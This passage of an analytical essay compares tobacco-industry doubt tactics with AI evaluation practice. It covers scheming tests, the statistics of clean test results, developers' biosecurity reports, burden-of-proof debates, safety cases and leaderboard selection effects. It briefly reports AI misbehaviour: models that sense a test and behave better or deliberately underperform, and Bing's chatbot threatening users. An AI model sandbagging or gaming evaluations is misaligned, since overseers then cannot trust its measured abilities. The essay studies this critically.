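In AI, some critics make the opposite complaint, that researchers design tests to find harm. They mean tests for scheming, which is when a model deceives people to pursue its own goals. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, describing the methods as "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming "skip basic scientific rigor". The criticism is partly fair, because a contrived story can push a model towards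 the behaviour the testers hope to show. But José Orallo, who studies evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that AI evaluation in general is "in disarray". Critics who reject an alarming result because the test was contrived and had few trials should also reject a reassuring result from a test with the same flaws.

### How a test can miss a danger

A developer that wanted a model to look safe could choose tasks that have little to do with the danger, or ones so easy that older models already get nearly everything right. It could test the model with safeguards on, so that the model refuses to answer and appears not to know. It could also give the model fewer attempts than a criminal would. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. With ten attempts, the tester has a 40 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least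 once, and with 100 a success is almost certain.

Too few trials can also hide misbehaviour. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 30 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the result is therefore compatible with any failure rate up to roughly one in ten. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

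| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Chance of this result if the model fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost nil |

A model that fails once in 1,000 times would get through 30 trials without a failure 97 per cent of the time. If it then handled a million similar requests a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day. The table also overstates the chance of detecting a failure, since 30 rewordings of one question amount to far fewer than 30 independent trials.

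A clean result, like the absence of a warning sign, is some evidence of safety if the test could have caught the danger. In *Smokescreen* (2025), the journalist Hiscott repeats the familiar warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but how much a clean result shows depends on the test's sensitivity. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model always passes. If the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the probability of danger to 9 per cent. If it catches only 20 per cent, a pass leaves the probability at 44 per cent. A company that reports "no evidence of risk" without saying how sensitive its test was therefore tells readers very little. Hiscott is right that benchmarks leave out many of the situations a model will meet after release, which makes that sensitivity harder to estimate.

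### What developers' reports let readers check

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover details such as which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were on, how the testers elicited its abilities and how well human experts did. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

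Even counting partial credit, the o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave full details of elicitation, included a sample question, or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and some companies published none. The three reports came out before the standard, so the companies weren't ignoring it.

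The Gemini report compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly equal on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, so that comparison makes Gemini look better than it should. Still, a reader of the original report would have had little idea that Gemini was performing at an expert level.

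The o3 report shows how the choice of test can mislead without anyone intending it. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which makes the test, later used a harder version that asks for all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. The easier version had hidden o3's improvement over o1. But SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI ran the test. The easier version also gave o3 a higher score than the harder one did, so a company trying to understate its model's knowledge would have had little reason to choose it.

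In other cases the published scores look alarming, but the company still concludes that the model is safe enough. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but that o3 had not reached its high-risk threshold. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in OpenAI's report and did well on the fourth, and OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its conclusion. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same complaint about Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It adds that all three companies elicit too little of their models' capabilities in testing, and that outsiders can't tell how much difference this makes.

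Elicitation should match what a determined attacker would do, but companies seldom show that theirs does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because the developer listed sensible techniques but never compared them with the efforts of a likely attacker. Readers often can't judge the testers either, since *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Comparisons between models and people may be unreliable too. *Position* (2025), a review of human baselines, judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented.

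Newer reports have some of the same faults. In 2026 Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that Anthropic had overstated how far outsiders could verify its report and understated how serious some declines in safety were. The reviewers found similar limitations in OpenAI's and Google's reports, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data.

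Most of these gaps have plausible innocent causes. Expert baselines and thousands of trials cost money, and testers often have little time before a launch. They may withhold questions because published ones can leak into the next model's training data or help someone build a weapon. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual or deliberately do worse, so even a properly run test can give a falsely reassuring result. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that nineteenth-century chemists published conflicting formulas for the same compounds in good faith until they agreed on atomic weights.

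The omissions also look more like confusion than a plan. On the virology test, Google reported margins of error but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Confusion will become a weaker excuse as guidance improves. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government bodies, advises third-party evaluators on how to choose tests and elicit a model's abilities.

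Design bias is the easiest tactic for manufacturing doubt to detect from a published text, because the methods section describes the choices that matter. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could question the Trump result because the paper printed the figures before and after correction. In an AI report, a reader can compare how the company tested the abilities it advertises with how it tested the dangerous ones. If it gave the model tools, long reasoning and many attempts at programming problems, but only one attempt without these aids at each biology question, that would be a clear case of uneven strictness. Immature methods could not explain the difference, because the programming tests would show that the company knew how to test more thoroughly.

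This works only if the company discloses every design it tried. A company can try several designs in private and publish the one it likes, much as it can pick a leaderboard score from many private attempts. It can also mistake complete documentation for rigorous testing, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for bringing published test results together, warns that developers may present such documentation as proof that a test was rigorous. A report could meet all 28 STREAM criteria while describing a test too weak to find anything, although an expert could see from the report how weak the test was.

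## Demands for proof that shift the burden onto critics

A company benefits most from a test too weak to find anything when it can keep selling its product until someone else proves the product dangerous. Asking for evidence is a normal part of science, but a burden of proof also determines which side must provide evidence to get the decision it wants, and how much. The cigarette companies' call for more research in 1954 was only a request. In the 1990s, Philip Morris tried to get governments to adopt a formal standard of proof that the existing evidence on second-hand smoke could not meet.

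### How much proof is enough

In decision theory, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the harm, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of the precaution. If the harm would cost 100 times as much as the precaution, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. People buy smoke alarms on roughly this reasoning, without proof that their house will burn down.

The rule also works in reverse, so anyone who states the probability they would need before acting has implied how bad they think the harm would be.

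| Probability required before acting | Implied cost of the harm, compared with the precaution |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | twice |
| 95% | 1.05 times |

People who demand near-certainty probably think that the danger is very improbable or that the precaution wouldn't work. Hardly any of them believe that a catastrophe would be only about as bad as having to produce a safety report. It is better if they state their beliefs, because other people can then argue with them. The 95 per cent standard in statistics is a different quantity from the certainty they demand, and it takes no account of how bad the harm would be.

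The rule assumes that the precaution works. If it would remove only a quarter of the risk, the probability of harm has to reach 4 per cent, not 1, to justify it. The rule also counts costs the same whether the producer or the public bears them, and it requires numbers that perhaps nobody has. Someone who wants a regulation can always imagine a bigger disaster, and a harm a billion times as costly as the precaution would justify acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. An opponent can inflate the cost of the precaution by counting every medical discovery that a delayed AI model might have led to. People can therefore manufacture either alarm or doubt by exaggerating costs, without disputing the evidence.

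The rule also treats the choice as now or never, when the alternative is often to wait for a better study. Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 100 units, the precaution causes a loss of 1, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. Acting now loses 1 unit. If a free study is certain to settle the question before any harm occurs, waiting loses only 0.1 on average, because nine times in ten nobody will need the precaution. But if there is an even chance that a real danger does its damage before the study ends, waiting loses about 5 on average. The two policies have the same expected loss when that chance is 1 in 11. Whether it is better to wait therefore depends largely on how likely the evidence is to arrive in time.

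### "Sound science" becomes law

In the 1990s, Philip Morris faced a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classification of second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen and a large European study of passive smoking run by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) describes how the company responded. It used public relations firms to help set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, designed to look like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers. It also promoted a code called "Good Epidemiology Practices" at seminars in America, Europe and China, where its own role was hard to see.

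According to the European Environment Agency, Philip Morris's version of a code for good epidemiology would have had officials disregard any exposure that less than doubled the rate of a disease (a relative risk below 2). The estimates for second-hand smoke fell below that cut-off. Officials would also have disregarded a pollutant that raised deaths from a disease by half. If the disease normally kills 1 person in 100, that pollutant would cause 50,000 extra deaths among 10 million exposed people.

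Some caution about small relative risks is reasonable. People who breathe smoke at home may also differ from other people in diet or income, which could explain a small difference in disease rates. This is a reason to examine small effects more closely, but the code would have rejected them no matter how many careful studies agreed.

The documents leave little doubt about the companies' intent. British American Tobacco, which studied the Philip Morris campaign, wanted European law to require "structured risk assessment". The company predicted in a 1995 document that this would "remove the possibility of introducing public smoking restrictions" based on claims about risk. It worked through a Brussels think tank because it had learned that a campaign with known tobacco links would probably fail. The European Union never adopted the epidemiology code, as far as the European Environment Agency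 could tell, but in 1997 it added to its treaty a duty to minimise burdens on business.

The campaign had more success in the United States. *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) found that Philip Morris helped draft laws that would let companies obtain researchers' confidential data and reanalyse it by standards the industry had devised. Its allies included the American Petroleum Institute and the National Rifle Association, according to *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* (Baur, Soskolne and Bero, 2019). In 1998 Congress opened the data behind federally funded studies to public requests, and in 2000 it passed the Data Quality Act, which makes agencies set standards for the information they publish and answer complaints about it. Congress added both measures to spending bills without holding a hearing.

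Open data and accurate government statistics are worth having, whoever lobbies for them. These laws are suspicious because they did not apply to research paid for by industry. UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005) quotes Lisa Bero, one of the researchers who studied the documents, pointing out that public health campaigners could not use the data quality law to challenge a company's science.

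The same 2005 account described a "chilling effect" on public health agencies, which now looks exaggerated. Sharfstein (2026) reports in *Learning to Love the Data Quality Act* that the health department received only 81 complaints under the Act in its first 25 years, and that fears it would paralyse regulators proved unfounded. The count covers one department and leaves out the EPA, where chemical companies had more to gain. Still, a law with manipulative origins can have modest effects. Sharfstein, a former health official, now wants scientists to use the Act against the government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cited it when altering a web page that said vaccines do not cause autism, on the ground that studies "have not ruled out the possibility", which no number of studies could do completely.

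The EPA went further in January 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, when it finalised a rule giving less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public. As E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule* explains, this created problems for research that relies on people's medical records, which scientists usually promise to keep private. Much of the evidence that pollution harms people comes from such research.

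The rule lasted less than a month. On 1 February, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) struck it down at the request of the EPA, by then under President Biden, and the environmental groups that had sued did not object. The EPA had issued the rule under its power to manage its internal operations, and the judge had concluded that a rule about which studies count was too substantive for that. The court did not decide whether the rule was good science policy.

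The idea came back in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to follow "Gold Standard Science" and publish the data and models behind their decisions. Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science* notes an exception for sensitive personal and business information. The order as written is therefore less sweeping than the EPA rule, but how officials apply it matters more than its wording. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, reports in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression* that the EPA cited gold standard science in March 2026 when it proposed weaker limits on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas.

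Under a rule like the EPA's, an AI regulator could count only public evidence and would have to ignore much of what METR saw at Anthropic. Because developers hold most of the confidential data, a company could weaken the case for regulating it by publishing less.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Opponents of California's SB 1047 brought the argument to AI in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a comparable disaster. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of this kind from advanced models. Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

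Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published the most careful version of this position. The argument of Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, runs roughly like this:

1. Scientists understand the risks of AI poorly, and disagree about which ones matter and when they might materialise.
2. A significant law passed without that understanding may do more harm than good.
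3. So before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard.
4. Researchers should study marginal risk, meaning what AI adds to the danger already posed by tools such as search engines.

Almost nobody disputes that scientists understand the risks poorly. The main disagreement is over the demand for a high standard of evidence. Burdensome, hard-to-reverse laws should need stronger evidence than lighter ones, as the decision rule also implies. But under that rule the required probability should also fall as the possible harm grows, and Bommasani and colleagues didn't allow for that. They also didn't define "highly committal". A ban on training large models clearly qualifies and a duty to register them probably doesn't, but SB 1047 contained both paperwork requirements and a prohibition, so people who accepted the principle could still disagree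 about the bill.

Arvind Narayanan, who signed that article, and Sayash Kapoor made a more radical objection in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They argued that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful", because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, nobody can supply the probability that the decision rule needs. This is a good argument against anyone who claims to know that the risk is 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent, but a weaker one for doing nothing, because a government that does nothing also relies on an assumption about the probability. When nobody knows the probability, it is sensible to look for measures that would be worth their cost across a wide range of values, and those are mostly cheap.

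*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the main reply, reaches a similar conclusion. It starts from the claim that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Researchers also find some harms easier to measure than others, and have no record of harms that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. That record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent, by the same arithmetic that applies to clean tests of an AI model.

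Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process rules govern how developers go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition labels does. Ignorance about risks may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it makes labeling more urgent because labels supply the missing information. They list 15 process measures that can be adopted before anyone settles which risks are real, including registering models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

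A duty to keep records would also counteract the legal advice companies normally get. Casper and colleagues quote a guide for businesses warning that an engineer's helpful email about a design flaw may later cause the company to lose in court.

The argument so far is strong and doesn't depend on anybody's motives, but the other half does. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three statements came from a cancer doctor defending tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and Lofgren's letter in 2024. The statements do sound alike. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together AI. The article later carried a note that some affiliations were missing, without listing them.

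The missing disclosures were a real fault, since a legislator reading a political statement by professors would want to know that some of them ran AI companies. But Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which implies a motive they don't establish. The people involved were well known, and their jobs were public knowledge. Most of the 17 were not among the five, and the article asked for more transparency, a registry of capable models and early warning systems. Companies trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for these. Casper and colleagues also thank Bommasani and another of the 17 for discussions, as people usually do with opponents they believe to be sincere.

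The guessing game that Casper and colleagues present proves even less. People use the same words to ask for more evidence when they want delay and when the evidence is thin, so "we need more evidence before we act" is barely a warning sign. Someone could build an equally hard quiz from scares that came to nothing, where the sceptics were right. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against "jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context" a few pages before the quiz. They close with S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Green may be right, but innocent people often react this way first too.

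A better objection is that process rules can themselves be a burden. Casper and colleagues describe the cost of registering a model as practically negligible. But the Data Quality Act was a process rule, and its backers liked it because they thought procedure could slow a government down. The EPA's data rule also seemed purely procedural until a judge examined it closely. Fifteen reporting duties could burden a small developer far more than they would Google. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this. They also reply that paperwork would lead to bans only if it revealed something alarming, and Hiscott adds that legislators would still have to pass the ban separately. These are fair answers, though a company might reasonably fear that rivals and plaintiffs will read its reports less generously than regulators do.

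The two sides have since moved closer. In July 2025 Bommasani, Narayanan and others published a follow-up article in *Science*, this time listing their company ties. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to stymie governance, and said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't paralyse governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, counts modelling, simulation and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm. California later passed a narrower law, mostly about disclosure.

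Some of the evidence that Lofgren found missing now also exists. OpenAI has reported that its models were close to helping novices make biological weapons, and METR has estimated how much AI is speeding up AI development. Neither is an observed catastrophe, so someone who insists on observed harm can still say there is none. The remaining disagreement is over substantive rules and how far a forecast or laboratory test can justify them.

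In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to American agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues consider this deeply at odds with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delaying tactic.

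That conclusion goes too far, because Tran and colleagues didn't check whether the businesses that cited few sources were the ones that had called for evidence. Trade associations, which speak for many of the same companies, cited about two-thirds more sources than individual businesses did. A citation count also leaves out what a company knows firsthand. The study does weaken one theory of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical information. It found little sign of that in the comments, though companies have other ways to reach a regulator.

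### Testing a demand for proof

The wording of a demand for proof reveals little, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone could obtain the evidence before the harm occurs. If a legislator will act on AI-assisted bioweapons only after an attack, no one can. Controlled tests of what a model can do, however, could provide evidence in time.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the people who must produce it can't get it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes this problem in court. People who sue over an AI system's decisions need the company's records to prove their case, but a judge may not order the company to hand them over without clear evidence that there is a case. Many claims fail before trial for this reason, which favours the company even if nobody intended it.

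It also matters whether the person demanding proof helps to provide it. According to the European Environment Agency, Philip Morris called for stricter proof about second-hand smoke while its laboratory in Germany had unpublished studies indicating that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Bommasani and colleagues do much better, because the transparency they asked for would help their opponents as much as themselves. An AI company that calls for evidence while refusing access to outside testers does worse, although it may be protecting trade secrets.

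The last warning sign is a standard of proof that rises once somebody meets it. Testers might show that a model answers virology questions as well as an expert, only to be told that quizzes don't count and that they need a trial with novices in a laboratory. The objection may be sound, since answering questions is not the same as growing a virus, but a critic who held that view could have said so before seeing the score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends fixing the standard before testing where feasible, and justifying it by how severe and how reversible a mistake would be. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar blueprint in 2024 that matches possible findings to policy responses in advance. A company or campaigner who refuses to name any finding that would change their mind gives outsiders better evidence of bad faith than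 any slogan, though people who are merely stubborn also refuse.

### When developers must show that a model is safe

The burden can also fall on the developer, who may not release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that the model won't help anyone cause mass casualties, and breaks it into smaller ones. For example, the developer might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that its safeguards would stop anyone from extracting that knowledge. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and an assessor tries to find the weakest claim.

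When critics must prove danger, a company gains from not looking for it. A safety case requires the company to prove safety, so a missing test counts against it, and the assessor doesn't have to work out whether the cause was deceit, haste or a shortage of staff. The 2026 proposal for setting standards in advance includes a similar "Validity Case", which adds the sensible condition that strong evidence on one point should not hide a serious weakness on another, as happens when an assessor averages everything into a single score.

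Putting the burden of proof on developers can also be abused, because safety can be as hard to prove as danger. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure, all resembling real use. A regulator who demanded proof that a model could never cause a disaster would be asking for the impossible, like someone who demanded proof that vaccines never cause autism. Campaigners who want a ban until developers prove safety should therefore also be able to state what proof would satisfy them, and it should be possible to produce that proof.

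Developers also write their own safety cases, and people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to find reasons. The value of a safety case therefore depends largely on whether the assessor can see the underlying data and refuse permission.

Anthropic gave an unusual example of a developer acting without waiting for proof. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The rule is meant to work this way because a company that waited until it observed runaway progress would act too late.

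The statement can also be read less favorably. Investors may like to hear that progress will be rapid, although exaggerating in a securities filing is risky. Anthropic based the decision on future models, which let it avoid conceding that its current ones had already crossed the threshold. METR had thought it plausible that the models in use that August had done so. Anthropic also wrote the threshold itself and decided when it had met it. Under a safety case regime, an outside assessor would have made that decision, possibly months earlier.

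## Journals, benchmarks and standards bodies under industry influence

An outside assessor is an improvement only if the developer can't steer the assessor's decisions. The same goes for the journals, benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing models), leaderboards and standards committees that people trust more than a company's word. Such a venue is captured if an interested party can change what it accepts, what it measures or how it rules.

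Sponsorship alone doesn't meet this test. Large technology companies have sponsored FAccT, a leading conference on the social effects of AI, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) worry that such money influences research. Yet they presented that paper at FAccT, even though it calls on policymakers to treat the power of AI companies as an emergency. Sponsors who controlled which papers the conference accepted would presumably have kept it out. Its acceptance doesn't rule out subtler influence, for instance over which topics get a session.

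### Three journals

Legg and colleagues list funding or creating journals among the corporate practices they catalogued, and the tobacco industry came close to having its own. In the late 1980s it helped to set up the International Society of the Built Environment, which published *Indoor and Built Environment*. Garne, Watson and colleagues used tobacco companies' documents to identify who ran the society and the journal in their 2005 paper, *Environmental tobacco smoke research published in the journal Indoor and Built Environment*. All six members of the society's executive in 1992, and seven of the eight in 2002, had financial links to the industry through its lawyers. About two-thirds of the journal's editorial board had tobacco ties. Roughly 60 per cent of the journal's papers on second-hand smoke reached conclusions that suited the industry, and about nine in ten of those had an author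 with a history of tobacco ties.

The documents show that the tobacco industry helped to create the journal and that people it had paid held most of the seats. This is stronger evidence than the lopsided conclusions, which alone wouldn't prove much because researchers with tobacco industry funding would naturally send their work to a friendly journal.

The journal *Climate Research* was less protected against industry influence than most because authors could choose which of its ten editors handled their paper, but its editors resisted. In January 2003 it published a review by the astrophysicists Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, who concluded that the twentieth century was probably not the warmest of the past thousand years. The paper disclosed that the American Petroleum Institute had paid for part of the work. Chris de Freitas, an editor who was sceptical of mainstream climate science,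 handled it. Soon and Baliunas had counted unusually wet or dry periods as support for their conclusion, and had not shown that different regions were warm at the same time.

The incoming editor-in-chief, Hans von Storch, wrote an editorial saying that the review process had failed. He resigned when the publisher wouldn't print it without the other editors' agreement, and about half of the editors eventually left. The publisher then conceded that the journal should have asked for revisions. No evidence has emerged that the oil industry steered the decision to publish, so the journal looks badly designed rather than captured, because a sympathetic author needed to find only one sympathetic editor. Emails stolen from climate scientists and published in 2009 show that some of them had discussed urging colleagues to boycott the journal, which was an attempt to pressure it from the other side.

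A company can get a ghostwritten paper published without a friendly editor. In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, found no health risk to people under expected conditions of use, and thanked scientists at Monsanto, Roundup's maker, for their contributions. In 2017 a lawsuit over glyphosate and cancer made Monsanto's emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes an employee who was planning another paper. The employee suggested saving money by having Monsanto do the writing, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

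By then the review had been widely cited. Retraction Watch counts 614 citations in the Web of Science database, while the paper's defenders count more than 1,200, presumably in a broader database. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who study how companies influence science, found it among the most cited 0.1 per cent of academic work on glyphosate. They report in their Undark article *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that government health agencies kept citing it without caveats after 2017. Wikipedia's editors defended using it, arguing that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it.

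The journal retracted the paper in late November 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of its two editors-in-chief, said that nobody had complained to him until Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to him in July, and that the investigation then took a month. The retraction notice gave two main reasons. Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without being named as authors, and the named authors had relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to rule out cancer although other studies existed. The EPA has said that its new assessment of glyphosate won't rely on the paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

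Sixty-six researchers want the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, object that the retraction notice identifies no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Williams, Kroes and Munro couldn't have seen them, and that their paper disclosed this. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that its reviewers had understood Monsanto's role and that ghostwriting would not have changed their assessment. Williams's college looked into the matter that year and found no evidence of ghostwriting.

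Some of this is persuasive. Regulators who did see the competitors' studies reached similar conclusions, so the retraction is poor evidence that glyphosate is dangerous, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies it as probably carcinogenic. But thanking people for "scientific support" doesn't tell readers that they may have drafted the text. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), Borgert, whose past clients include Monsanto and its present owner, Bayer, accepted that Monsanto's scientists probably should have been authors if the email was accurate. Borgert also argued that universities are biased because academics get papers and grants for finding harm but not for finding nothing. That is a good reason to look for unpublished null results, but it doesn't excuse concealing who wrote a paper.

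The supporting evidence is also less independent than Borgert and colleagues suggest. The toxicologist Helmut Greim, lead author of one of the later reviews they rely on, from 2015, was among the scientists whose names the Monsanto employee had proposed adding to a paper. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher is investigating that review and a 2013 paper by two others named in the email, Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Greim and the editor-in-chief of the journal that published both papers signed the call to reverse the retraction.

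Still, the employee sent the email after the 2013 paper was already in print, so it can't show that Monsanto wrote the paper. Kirkland denies any ghostwriting, and a co-author of the 2015 review stands by it. That review openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author. One of the three researchers who pressed for retraction, Jason MacLean, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. The publisher hasn't said what new information it received.

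Monsanto needed only three signatures, so it didn't have to capture the journal. The journal may still have been easy to influence. Undark cites an analysis of its papers on tobacco and nicotine from January 2013 to June 2015, which found that 96 per cent had authors with tobacco ties and that none reached a negative conclusion. The journal has since changed editors and stopped considering work that tobacco companies support.

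### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

AI companies have less reason to court journals, because much AI safety research appears first as preprints, which no journal has to accept, and developers publish their own test results. But they lack a neutral party to vouch for those results, and the organizations that run benchmarks and leaderboards can fill that role.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two kinds of leaderboard whose operators keep some or all of the process private. On the first kind, such as Scale AI's, the operator writes the questions and keeps them secret. This stops developers from training on the questions, but outsiders have to trust the operator. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale, which is a large tie but isn't evidence that Scale has favoured Meta's models. On the second kind, such as Chatbot Arena, members of the public type a question, read answers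 from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores that work like chess ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

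Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if all 27 versions are equally good, because each score is the model's true level plus some luck in who voted. Any one score has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being more than two standard errors too high. With 27 scores, the chance that at least one is too high by that much is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or nearly a half, and the highest score is on average about two standard errors above the true level. The size of this error in points depends on the number of votes. The table assumes evenly matched opponents.

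| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | With 300 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 17 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 31 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 40 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 50 points | 16 points |

Luck therefore gives a modest advantage once a model has thousands of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated a much bigger gain, about 100 points from ten versions. Luck alone would produce that only if the standard error were about 65 points, so most of the gain presumably came from real differences in how much voters would like the versions. A company that picks the best of ten different versions has found a better-liked model, but a rival that could enter only one would look worse than it is, because the rankings would also reflect how many versions each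 company tried.

The operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked. They said such tests helped developers release the version people preferred, and they disputed the simulation. The operators could remove most of the effect of luck by discarding the private votes and scoring the released model on new ones, because a version that scored well by luck is unlikely to do so again.

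New votes don't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second place on Chatbot Arena for an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have been clearer about this, and changed their rules. Developers therefore had some control over what the leaderboard showed, but the operators had offered that control openly and could withdraw it.

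### Who paid for FrontierMath

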